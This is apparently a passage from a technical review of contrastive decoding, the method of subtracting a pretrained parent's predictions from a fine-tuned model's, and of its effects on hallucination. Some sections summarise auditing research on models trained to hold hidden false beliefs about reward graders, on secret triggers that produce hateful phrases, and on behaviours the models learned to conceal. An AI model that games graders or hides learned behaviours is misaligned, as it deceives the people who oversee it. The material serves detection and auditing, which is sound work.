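Contrasting the two models is most likely to correct an error when the pretrained model gives more probability to an outdated or merely familiar fact than to the one in the document, and the fine-tuning examples stick closely to their documents. Such training moves probability from the remembered "David Cameron" towards the document's "Boris Johnson", and subtracting the pretrained model's predictions can move it the rest of the way if training stopped too early. After general instruction tuning, or training on summaries that add names from memory, the same subtraction may make this error more common.

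The contrast can't supply facts the model lacks, but it should also make wrong guesses about unfamiliar subjects rarer if fine-tuning taught the model to refuse questions about them. The model would then refuse more questions that it could have answered. If fine-tuning instead taught the model to give long, detailed answers regardless of what it knew, the contrast would lead it to invent more.

Some of the parent model's answers are wrong because they are not the kind of answer the question calls for. Held-out accuracy rose early in the Alpaca experiment, so fine-tuning apparently corrects some of these errors, and a weak contrast might correct a few more. Contrast can correct few such errors in a model that has fully learned the format.

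The clearest case against subtracting the pretrained model's predictions is facts that fine-tuning has weakened or overwritten. The pretrained model still favours the right answer, so every increase in alpha moves the output further from that answer. For these errors, it makes more sense to use the pretrained model's predictions than to subtract them.

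## What the difference between the two models' predictions contains

At most positions in a chat model's answer, the pretrained parent would have chosen the same next token. Lin (not the Lin of *FLAME*), Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using 1,000 answers that chat models wrote with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the parent the same question and answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 and its chat version, that token was the parent's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

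The tokens that the pretrained model ranked lower than the chat model did mostly set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The models mostly agreed on factual words. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the pretrained model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, and it could write the answer by itself after the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on, presumably because the text so far already had the chat model's style.

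Two later papers repeated the count for other kinds of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) did so for supervised training on reasoning problems, and *ADEPT* (2025) did so for continual pretraining, in which a model trains further on raw text to learn about a subject.

| Further training | Parent's first choice | Second or third | Lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat tuning (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
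| Supervised training on reasoning (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Continual pretraining of the full model (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continual pretraining, more selective method (*ADEPT*) | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and test questions differ. Still, training meant to add knowledge changed about as many tokens as training meant to produce a polite assistant. The number of changed tokens is therefore weak evidence of whether fine-tuning changed a model's knowledge or its style. Finding out requires looking at which tokens changed.

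Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's predictions at fewer positions than supervised training does. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model's full next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On competition mathematics, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with a stricter one. Supervised training of the same original model changed the predictions at far more positions.

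These few changes accounted for the improvement in accuracy. When the researchers generated text from the parent and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with ones sampled from the trained model, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the parent's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the parent's level. A small difference in predictions can produce a real gain in accuracy, and amplifying that difference may help with reasoning, as it did when Wang and colleagues extrapolated logits from two checkpoints.

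In these counts, the changes from chat tuning fall mostly on tone, structure and refusals. If tuning moved a model part of the way towards an ideal model that knows more, we would expect many of the changes to fall on names, dates and numbers. Amplifying the changes might still prevent some false answers, since making the model more likely to write "However" or "cannot" can lead to a correction or a refusal.

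But the contrast can also change the output where the two models have the same first choice, for example when fine-tuning has partly overwritten a correct answer. The ranking method does not count these cases as changes. They may occur mostly where the parent is unsure. *Nudging* (2024) found that chat models disagree with their parents more often when the parent gives its own first choice a low probability. The parent can be unsure about wording as well as facts.

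### Scaling the fine-tuned part inside the network

One can also strengthen or weaken fine-tuning inside the network, before it produces any logits. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, the hidden state, which it passes to the next layer. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo* (short for Tuning Contribution), split each layer's output into what the parent's layer would have added and the rest, which they attribute to fine-tuning. If x is the hidden state entering a layer, the next one is

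x + f_ref(x) + c × [f_ft(x) − f_ref(x)]

where f_ref and f_ft are the parent's and the fine-tuned model's versions of that layer. At c = 1 the parent's terms cancel and the result is the ordinary fine-tuned model. Setting c to 1.25 strengthens the fine-tuned part by a quarter. This resembles the contrast with alpha = 0.25, but it acts at every layer, so later layers receive a hidden state that earlier ones have already altered.

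Nuti and colleagues tried seven values of c between 0.75 and 1.25 on MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams. For each exam, they chose the best value on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy improved significantly on 71% of the exams, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.7 points. Llama 2 7B improved by 4.7 points on the humanities exams, while Gemma 7B hardly changed. Because the search included values on both sides of 1, these gains show that the amount of fine-tuning matters, but not that more of it is better. If an ideal model lay beyond the fine-tuned one, values above 1 should consistently work best.

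Raising c from 1 to 1.25 also increased the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, which Nuti and colleagues take as a sign that such beliefs were strongly represented in the fine-tuning data. The same adjustment therefore affects both factual accuracy and opinions that have nothing to do with it.

They also define a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to processing a given prompt. They add up the fine-tuned parts over all layers at the last token, do the same for the parent's parts, and divide the size of the first sum by the combined size of both, which gives a value between 0 and 1. For eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. Among harmful requests to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, English ones scored highest and Malayalam ones lowest.

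A contrast strength chosen on English questions may therefore have a much weaker effect in a language that fine-tuning barely covered. The measure is only a rough guide to this, because it can change differently from the final predictions. When Nuti and colleagues added more and more examples of refusals to a prompt, the measure rose, but the difference between the two models' final hidden states at first shrank.

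### Reading the training data from the difference

Researchers who audit models use the difference to find out what fine-tuning taught. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute it for every token v in the vocabulary:

Δ(v) = logit_ft(v) − logit_ref(v)

The method runs both models over the openings of ordinary web pages, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 pages, without generating any text. At each position it records the 100 tokens with the largest Δ, then counts how often each token appears in these lists.

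The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the automatic graders used in AI training, and then to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even in dishes where it makes no sense. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most strengthened tokens at 12.5% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language mentioned in another belief) at 14.9%, and "AI" at about 60%. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

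The web pages were a general sample rather than texts about chocolate or Kotlin. Correcting the parent's errors on them would not make "chocolate" more likely at one position in eight, so this part of the difference can't be a correction. It is a general shift towards the subjects of the fine-tuning data.

The difference between the two models' predictions also includes style. When one model was trained on documents with headings in capitals, one cluster of strengthened tokens consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments. In a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" were among the most strengthened tokens. Those words may well accompany more careful answers, but Kocher and colleagues did not test this.

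Most strengthened tokens remain too improbable to appear in the output. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in a sentence about football from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the plausibility cut-off still removes it. Kocher and colleagues note that when sampling from amplified predictions, the amplification needed to produce such a token may be so strong that the text stops making sense. The general push toward fine-tuning subjects therefore matters most where such a subject is already a plausible continuation.

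Brzozowski and colleagues deliberately created that situation by using uninformative openings, which leave almost any subject plausible. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, samples 50 contrasted texts at alpha = 1, and a language model summarises them before the grading. They tested four models, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of false documents. One set claimed that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when they had rejected it.

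In 16 of the 20 cases, the summary averaged at least 4 out of 5, a score that requires at least two specific planted details, such as a name or a percentage. Another method, based on the models' internal activity, averaged 2.4 and usually identified only the general subject.

Only part of this came from the contrast. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model already scored 3.71 when sampled with the cut-off but no subtraction, and the contrast raised its score to 4.31. The improvement was much larger for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose ordinary samples had revealed little. A user of a large fine-tuned model might therefore see few of its planted falsehoods until someone applied the contrast.

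The output also contained falsehoods that had entered the training documents by accident. The language model that wrote the documents had repeatedly invented an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a neurologist in those on drug approval and a materials chemist in those on Roman concrete.

| Subject of the documents | Training documents naming her | Contrasted outputs naming her |
| --- | --- | --- |
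| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Brzozowski and colleagues could not explain the cake-baking figure, though they suspect that different versions of the software wrote different parts of that collection. All these outputs used alpha = 1, so the table doesn't show how much the contrast added, but it does show that invented details from the background of synthetic training data can appear in contrasted text as often as the intended content. This matters in practice because developers increasingly fine-tune on text written by other models.

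### Making rare bad answers common

The same formula can turn a fault that users would almost never see into a frequent one. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, describe the method as a way of testing models before release. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.) They write it as

amplified logits = logits_after + alpha × (logits_after − logits_before)

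which is the contrast formula with its terms rearranged. The table shows three of their tests.

| Training | Behaviour counted | alpha | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Secret trigger that produces a hateful phrase | The phrase, without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
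| Reinforcement learning, 5% complete | Compliance with a request for a hurtful message | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The medical test matters most for hallucination, because 95% of the training examples were good advice and the contrast was weak. Amplification still made harmful answers about 300 times as common on a question unrelated to medicine, so it did not filter out the effect of the bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath did not measure medical accuracy, so the medical advice itself may have improved or worsened.

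A weak contrast can have such a large effect because small changes multiply over the length of an answer. Suppose fine-tuning made every token of a 25-token harmful answer twice as likely. With alpha = 0.3, the contrast multiplies each token's probability by another 2^0.3, or 1.23, before rescaling. Over 25 tokens, these factors multiply to 2^7.5, or about 180. The contrast would boost a confident false paragraph in the same way if fine-tuning had made its wording more likely throughout.

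The third test is a rough check on whether amplification shows what more training would produce. It used OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and the last stage of that model's normal training, with no planted fault. If the logits changed linearly during this stage, an alpha of 20 applied after 5% of the training would extrapolate to 21 × 5%, or 105% of the training, and the amplified model should behave much like the finished one. The finished model complied with the request once in 100 attempts, while the amplified early model complied once in 25.

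The amplified model seems to have gone beyond what the rest of the training produced, though one prompt is not conclusive and training may not have moved at a steady rate. Aranguri and McGrath warn that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is. They also note that a suitable alpha depends on the size of the logit differences. An alpha of 20 gave coherent answers early in training, when the two models were nearly identical, but alpha should be lower later. The same alpha can therefore produce different amounts of change in different pairs of models.

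### How far the results apply to broadly tuned models

Much of the evidence that the difference reveals training data comes from models fine-tuned on a single subject, which exaggerates the effect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They subtracted the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of random web pages and averaged the result. They gave an AI agent the tokens this average corresponded to and text that the model wrote when they added the average to its activity. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them.

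Minder and colleagues think these traces are a kind of overfitting. When every training document is about cake, a network can reduce its training error by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity with the original's, but only along the direction of the average difference. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested, but improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them. In those two models, at least part of what fine-tuning added worsened predictions outside its own subject, and amplifying it should worsen them further.

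The remedy was to mix unrelated text into the training data. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. For one small Llama model, the mixing also made the false facts harder to learn, so part of the weakening came from weaker learning. Some traces remained even with two web texts for every fine-tuning document, when Kocher and colleagues, working with logits, still found more relevant tokens than the activity-based method.

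Ordinary chat tuning, which covers thousands of subjects, left few or no detectable traces of this kind, so the contrast is unlikely to make a general assistant keep returning to one subject or one invented expert. But many deployed models are tuned for chat first and then on a company's documents or a single task. When Minder and colleagues compared models trained in this order directly with their pretrained parents, the agent could still name the narrow subject about as well as before. Subtracting the pretrained parent's predictions from such a model's would amplify the effects of both stages, and those of the narrow stage would probably be more visible.

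The format of the training data also matters. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on 56 models with implanted behaviours that they had learned not to admit. One method, which looks for the main direction of change in the weights, worked well on models trained on synthetic documents but did little better than the baseline on models trained on conversation transcripts. The other, which amplifies logit differences, exposed relevant tokens that normal sampling would have left out.

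The contrast is calculated the same way after broad or narrow training, so it further raises the probability of a false claim that fine-tuning has made more likely. In a broadly tuned model, this increase should appear mainly when a question is about the claim's subject. That makes it harder to notice, because a benchmark may contain no question on that subject, and the average score could rise while the model assigns more probability to the few false claims it was taught.

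## Experiments that subtract the pretrained model

Few experiments subtract a pretrained model's predictions from those of a model fine-tuned from it and then count hallucinations. The main tests on text measure task accuracy or how much a judge likes the answers. The main test that counts hallucinations uses models that describe images, and some of those models may not have been fine-tuned from the network being subtracted.

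### A LoRA model minus its base model

Heisler and colleagues' method, Contrastive LoRA Decoding (CoLD), subtracts the base model's predictions from those of its LoRA fine-tuned version. It uses the contrast formula and the plausibility cut-off unchanged. They tuned alpha (the contrast strength) and the cut-off fraction for each task on validation data but don't list the values, so their results can't show how accuracy depends on alpha.

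The main experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and adapters that other researchers had published. The three tasks were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and ViGGO. In ViGGO, a model turns a structured list of facts about a video game into a sentence. ViGGO outputs are scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a human-written version.

| Decoding | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | ViGGO (BLEU) |
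| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, greedy | 14.32% | 32.35% | 20.89 |
| LoRA model, greedy | 27.06% | 49.75% | 31.79 |
| LoRA model minus a 1.1-billion-parameter model | 28.43% | – | – |
| LoRA model minus its base model | 33.06% | 49.87% | 31.89 |

The improvement in mathematics is 6.0 points (the paper gives 5.54, which doesn't match its own figures). The other two improvements are close to zero. The 0.12-point difference on CommonsenseQA is about one question in 800. Heisler and colleagues had tuned the settings for each task, so no setting they tried seems to have helped much there.

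In a second mathematics test, with Microsoft's Phi-2, the base model scored 27.45%, the LoRA model 41.18% and the contrast 43.14%. All three figures are multiples of 1/51, so the test may have had only 51 questions, in which case the contrast got one more right than the LoRA model.

ViGGO comes closest to a test of faithfulness, because the model has to express the supplied facts and nothing else. Heisler and colleagues suggest that the contrast favours varied and informative wording, while ViGGO needs exact wording. BLEU doesn't measure how many facts the model invents, so the contrast may have led to more or fewer of them.

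The mathematics result conflicts with that of Tao and colleagues, who found that subtracting the initial instruction-tuned model often lowered accuracy, most of all in mathematics. The LoRA model here was weak to begin with, at 27%, and may have had more errors that extra fine-tuning would fix. Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter base model also worked better here than subtracting a small one, whereas O'Brien and Lewis found that the subtracted model should be much weaker than the favoured one. To explain this, Heisler and colleagues argue that suppressing a strong model's subtle mistakes is more useful than suppressing a weak model's obvious ones.

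One of the paper's examples shows how poorly a final-answer score measures hallucination. The question asks where someone without a rosebush would get one, and the options include "garden center" and "formal garden". The LoRA model miscopied the options, listing "formal garden" twice and omitting "garden center", and then chose "formal garden". With the contrast, the model copied the list correctly and chose "garden center". But it also made the nonsensical claim that having no rosebush means "I currently have a rosebush or I previously had one", and the answer still counts as fully correct when scored for accuracy. The base model alone had already suggested a garden center, so in this case the contrast didn't work by removing one of that model's wrong answers.

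### Subtraction without the extra weight

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, subtract the pretrained model for a different purpose, to write training examples for other models. They argue that a chat model's answers combine knowledge from pretraining with an ability to follow instructions, and that a student model learns to follow instructions from examples much better than it learns knowledge. Their method, CoDIT, is therefore meant to suppress the pretrained knowledge. Their argument is worded much like the mixture assumption, but their ideal model is one that follows instructions more purely, and the argument gives no reason to expect that model to be more truthful.

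CoDIT scores each token by log p_ft − log p_ref, the rule of Li and colleagues, which the contrast formula approaches at very high alpha. If the cut-off is loose, this rule can reject an answer to which both models assign a high probability. Suppose both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, and fine-tuning has raised "Sydney" from 0.03 to 0.06. With a cut-off fraction of 0.06, which Ichinose and colleagues used for one of their models, the threshold is 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054, so "Sydney" remains a candidate. The rule then picks "Sydney", because its probability ratio is 2 and that of "Canberra" is 1. The ordinary formula with alpha = 1 would pick "Canberra", whose unnormalized probability would be 0.90, against 0.12 for "Sydney".

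Ichinose and colleagues had three chat models, with 8, 27 and 30 billion parameters, each answer 250,333 user instructions twice, once normally and once with the predictions of its pretrained version subtracted. They then trained three student models on each set of answers. In all nine pairs of teacher and student, the student trained on the contrasted answers scored higher than the one trained on the normal answers on both AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, which tests replies to real user requests. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark, it scored higher in only five pairs.

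The gains on WildBench were smaller under a stronger judge. For the seven pairs that both models judged, the gains were 1.4 to 6.0 points with GPT-4o and 0 to 2.1 points with GPT-5.5, which later judged 300 of the questions.

The ratings of the teachers' own answers are more relevant to hallucination. A judge model scored these answers from 1 to 10 and rated the contrasted ones about the same as the ordinary ones. Its instructions listed factual errors and hallucinations as reasons for a middling score, so a large increase in obvious errors would probably have lowered the ratings. This is weak evidence, since the judge had no reference answers to check against and could easily have missed a plausible falsehood. Still, it suggests that a very strong contrast need not ruin the text if a cut-off is in place. The exact cut-off mattered little. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, students trained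 on contrasted answers beat those trained on ordinary answers at every fraction tested from 0.001 to 0.1.

### The cost of a second prediction

CoLD needs two predictions per token but only one copy of the large model. The program sends each token as two requests in the same batch. One includes the adapter's number, and the other includes −1, which makes the software use the base weights alone. A routine written for Huawei's processors adds the adapter's small contribution to the first request only. The memory figure of 14.3 gigabytes covers only the weights, not the intermediate results for each request.

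A fully fine-tuned model shares no weights with its parent, so CoDIT has to hold both in memory.

| Measurement | Without contrast | With contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoLD, tokens per second | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| CoLD, average time per answer | 3.67 s | 2.62 s |
| CoDIT, time for 5,000 answers | 941 s | 1,477 s |
| CoDIT, peak memory | 91.7 GB | 183.4 GB |

Heisler and colleagues present the shorter time per answer as a 28% reduction in latency, but the model didn't generate tokens any faster. Multiplying speed by time gives about 82 tokens per answer with the contrast and 116 without it, so the saving comes from shorter answers. The test covered only 50 mathematics questions. Running one question at a time probably kept the speed from dropping, because it tends to leave the processor with spare capacity. On a busy server, the doubled work would reduce the number of users served. Without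 the special routine, the same method ran at 9.7 tokens per second.

CoDIT took 57% more time and twice the memory, which Ichinose and colleagues combine into a relative resource use of 3.14. This increase is easier to accept for a dataset that developers generate once than for a chatbot that needs the extra time and memory on every reply.

### Image descriptions

Manevich and Tsarfaty (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models (LVLMs) via Language-Contrastive Decoding (LCD)*, counted hallucinations. A vision-language model combines an image encoder, a language model and a module that connects them. Their method subtracts the prediction that the language model makes from the text alone from the full model's prediction, which also uses the image. After "An image of a man walking his", a language model gives "dog" a high probability, so the description may say "dog"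 even if the picture shows a bear. The subtraction should counteract this.

Whether the subtracted model is the parent depends on the system. The developers of InstructBLIP, which the experiments used in two versions, froze the language model and trained only other parts, so the finished system contains the same language model they started from. That model is the parent for the vision training, but it was already instruction-tuned and so is not a raw pretrained model. In the other two systems, LLaVA 1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, vision training changed the language model. Manevich and Tsarfaty write that they subtract the "internal LLM". If that means the copy inside the finished system, the model subtracted for these two systems is fine-tuned too, and the contrast removes only the effect of the image. Even with InstructBLIP, the two predictions differ in whether the model receives the image as well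 as in training, so LCD partly contrasts inputs.

They set the strength separately for each token:

alpha = 3 / H

H is the entropy of the language model's prediction, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and large when many tokens are about equally likely. If H uses natural logarithms, alpha is 4.3 for two equally likely tokens, 1.0 for twenty and 0.4 for a thousand. In the geometric mixture, these values amount to assuming that the language model's share is 81%, 50% and 30%. Alpha is larger when the language model is confident, on the idea that a confident model is more likely to override what the image shows.

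The rule has an obvious danger, because the language model is often confident and right. Suppose a picture shows a shaggy dog. The vision-language model gives "dog" 0.80 and "bear" 0.10, the language model gives them 0.90 and 0.02, and H is 0.5, which makes alpha 6. The score for "dog" is 0.80 × (0.80 / 0.90)^6, or 0.39, while the score for "bear" is 0.10 × 5^6, or about 1,560. The cut-off of one tenth doesn't help, since 0.10 is above the threshold of 0.08. With a fixed alpha of 0.5, "dog" would win by 0.75 to 0.22. (These probabilities are invented.)

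The method did well on long descriptions. Manevich and Tsarfaty asked each system for detailed descriptions of photographs from a standard set, sampled up to 250 tokens per description, and did not tune the settings. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

| System | Plain sampling | Top-p sampling | Fixed alpha of 0.5 | Variable alpha |
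| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 56.6 |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna | 30.8 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 17.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 62.4 | 61.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | – | 66.0 | – | 61.4 |

The descriptions don't seem to have become vaguer. GPT-4V, which saw the pictures, rated the contrasted descriptions as more accurate for all four systems, and their level of detail stayed about the same or rose. Scores for overlap with human captions also improved, apart from one small drop for LLaVA. For every system except InstructBLIP with Vicuna, most of the contrasted descriptions still mentioned something that wasn't in the picture.

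The reduction is about 10 points for both versions of InstructBLIP, where the subtracted model is the actual parent. Manevich and Tsarfaty suggest that a frozen language model keeps a stronger bias, which leaves more to correct. The evidence is weaker for the other two systems. With 500 pictures, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, and LLaVA's rate was only 2.2 points lower with the contrast than with plain sampling.

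It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the subtraction, because only the contrasted versions use the plausibility cut-off, and the experiment did not test the cut-off without the subtraction (alpha = 0). Both contrasted versions use the cut-off, so comparing them avoids this problem. The version with variable strength did 1.4 to 5.6 points better than the one with fixed strength, but its contrast was also usually stronger, which may explain the advantage.

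### Yes-or-no questions about the same pictures

In the second test, POPE, a system must say whether a named object is in a picture. The object is absent in half the questions. The score, F1, rises when the system finds more of the objects that are present and when a larger share of its "yes" answers are correct. F1 improved in 11 of 12 comparisons.

F1 can improve while hallucination gets worse, because finding more real objects can outweigh inventing a few more. The full results for three of the systems are detailed enough to separate these two effects. The figures below are for the hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

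| System | F1 | Absent objects wrongly reported | Present objects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna | 80.3 → 81.6 | 19.9% → 27.2% | 19.7% → 12.3% |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | 78.9 → 80.7 | 15.6% → 11.0% | 24.7% → 24.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 81.3 → 81.6 | 9.6% → 7.3% | 24.9% → 26.0% |

For InstructBLIP with Vicuna, the contrast increased the number of hallucinated objects by more than a third. It did the same on the two easier sets of questions. On one of these, F1 rose from 84.0 to 87.6, the largest gain in the experiment, while wrongly reported objects rose from 9.2% to 12.6%. F1 fell only once, when LLaVA reported fewer absent objects (2.1% instead of 3.4%) but missed more of the real ones.

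So the same contrast, on the same system, reduced invented objects in long descriptions and increased them in yes-or-no answers. This could happen if the language model, which doesn't receive the picture, tends to answer "no". Subtracting its prediction would then push answers towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the gains reported for contrastive decoding on POPE are misleading.

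### Stronger contrasts and other text tasks

The CoLD and LCD papers don't report tests across many fixed contrast strengths. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) does, using TruthfulQA and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. As the contrast strength, alpha, rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of answers that a judge model rated informative fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were truthful stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend, and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%.

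The comparison with ordinary greedy decoding, on 100 questions, shows what the contrast changed.

| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Contrast, alpha = 0.5 | 93% | 61% | 57% |

The share of useful true answers didn't rise. In the first column, the contrast appears to remove most of the false answers, but that column counts evasive answers as truthful. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious but not more accurate. Chat tuning often teaches caution, so we would expect amplifying its effects to do this. The evidence is limited because Sun doesn't identify the subtracted model, which may not be the parent, and tested most contrast strengths on only 50 questions.

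For summarisation, the available result is discouraging but indirect. Li and colleagues subtracted a small model that they had also fine-tuned to summarise. The resulting summaries overlapped less with human-written ones than when they subtracted a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to using no contrast. They explain that both models already give good summaries the highest probabilities, so subtracting the small one can correct little. A pretrained parent without summarisation training might behave differently, and overlap with a reference is a poor measure of invented content. In translation, *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) contrasts different inputs to a single model, so it doesn't test subtracting a parent.

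Of the experiments that use the exact formula, the test with planted falsehoods by Brzozowski and colleagues comes closest to counting false statements in text, but it is the worst case for the method. A test of the favourable case would fine-tune a model on summaries that stick closely to their documents, then compare the number of unsupported statements at several strengths with the number at alpha = 0, using the same cut-off. CoLD's data-to-text experiment had nearly the right design, but it measured overlap with a reference and didn't check the facts.

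## Experiments that use the pretrained model as help, or subtract a deliberately worsened model

In *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that giving the pretrained parent more influence over a chat model's answers mostly improved them. This suggests that the parent is not the main source of the chat model's factual errors. They also tried subtracting the parent on the same questions, so their results compare the two approaches.

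### Handing the facts to the pretrained model

Only a few tokens in an answer carry its facts, and Jin and colleagues call these critical tokens. In a reply about a mountain, they are its name, height and location, and the other words can vary without making the answer wrong. To collect examples, the researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write questions about Wikipedia articles, answer them, and list the critical tokens in its answers, which made up about 11% of all the answer tokens. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to recognise critical tokens. The answers didn't need to be true, because this classifier only learns where a fact belongs in a sentence.

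The chat model samples each token, and the classifier checks whether it is critical. If it is, the program replaces it with the pretrained model's most probable token. The pretrained model's prompt includes five example questions and answers to keep the model on task.

In the arithmetic mixture, this sets lambda to 1 at critical tokens and 0 elsewhere. A softer version averages the two models' probabilities equally at critical tokens, which creates the kind of mixture that subtraction is supposed to undo.

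The table gives the percentage of questions for which the reply contained the correct answer. Natural Questions (NQ), like TriviaQA, is a set of factual questions.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B, NQ | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, NQ | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, NQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model, greedy | 69.7 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 40.7 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
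| Chat model minus its parent | 68.3 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 41.7 | 76.1 | 43.8 |
| Equal average at critical tokens | 71.1 | 35.6 | 79.4 | 42.8 | 78.8 | 46.0 |
| Parent chooses critical tokens | 72.4 | 36.5 | 79.9 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 47.3 |
| Parent alone, greedy | 76.8 | 38.3 | 83.4 | 42.8 | 76.6 | 35.3 |

Letting the pretrained model choose the critical tokens beat greedy decoding in all six comparisons, although the gain for the smallest Llama model on NQ was negligible. For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.0% on TriviaQA and from 46.7% to 51.9% on NQ. Subtracting the pretrained model lowered accuracy in two comparisons and raised it by about a point or less in the other four. Jin and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for TriviaQA and 0.6 for NQ, so some of those small gains could be due to chance.

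Choosing facts greedily instead of sampling them might explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. In a control experiment, the 70-billion-parameter chat model used its own top choice at uncertain tokens and reached only 84.0% on TriviaQA.

In one example, the question was which artist married Jane Asher in 1981. The largest chat model answered Paul McCartney under both greedy decoding and sampling. When the pretrained model chose the critical tokens, the answer was Gerald Scarfe, which is correct. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened a fact that the pretrained model could still supply, and subtracting the pretrained model's predictions makes this kind of error worse.

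The pretrained model can also help when it is the weaker model overall. Mistral's pretrained model scored 35.3% on NQ by itself, below the chat model's 43.1%, but combining the two raised the score to 47.3%. Jin and colleagues suspect that the example questions, which they had designed with Llama 2, didn't suit Mistral's pretrained model. Once the chat model had written the start of a sentence, the pretrained model could complete it with the right fact.

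This makes overall accuracy a poor guide to whether subtraction will help. By the earlier reasoning from error rates, subtraction should help only where the parent is less accurate, and only two of the six columns fit that pattern. This doesn't refute the reasoning, because the differences are small and only the parent had worked examples in its prompt. The score also counts a reply as correct if the right answer is among several guesses, so it would miss some hallucinations.

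For biographies, though, the method had no advantage over ordinary greedy decoding. FActScore, an automatic test, splits a biography into single facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. The share was 63.9% when critical tokens came from the parent and 63.8% with greedy decoding. Sampling from the chat model gave 58.0%, so the method avoided the errors that sampling adds while keeping nearly all of its variety. Jin and colleagues also point out that the method assumes chat training has damaged the model's factual recall. If a training procedure did no such damage, the parent would have nothing to restore.

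### Adding a small model's tuning to a large pretrained model

Proxy-tuning keeps the pretrained model in charge throughout and adds to it what a smaller model learned in fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, score each token by

logit_large,ref + (logit_small,ft − logit_small,ref)

This is the *DExperts* formula with a tuned small model as the expert and its untuned parent as the anti-expert. It subtracts a small pretrained model but adds a larger one, so the net effect is to strengthen what pretraining supplied. If the large and small models were the same, the two pretrained terms would cancel and leave the ordinary fine-tuned model. In that case, multiplying the difference between the tuned and untuned terms by 1 + alpha gives the contrast formula.

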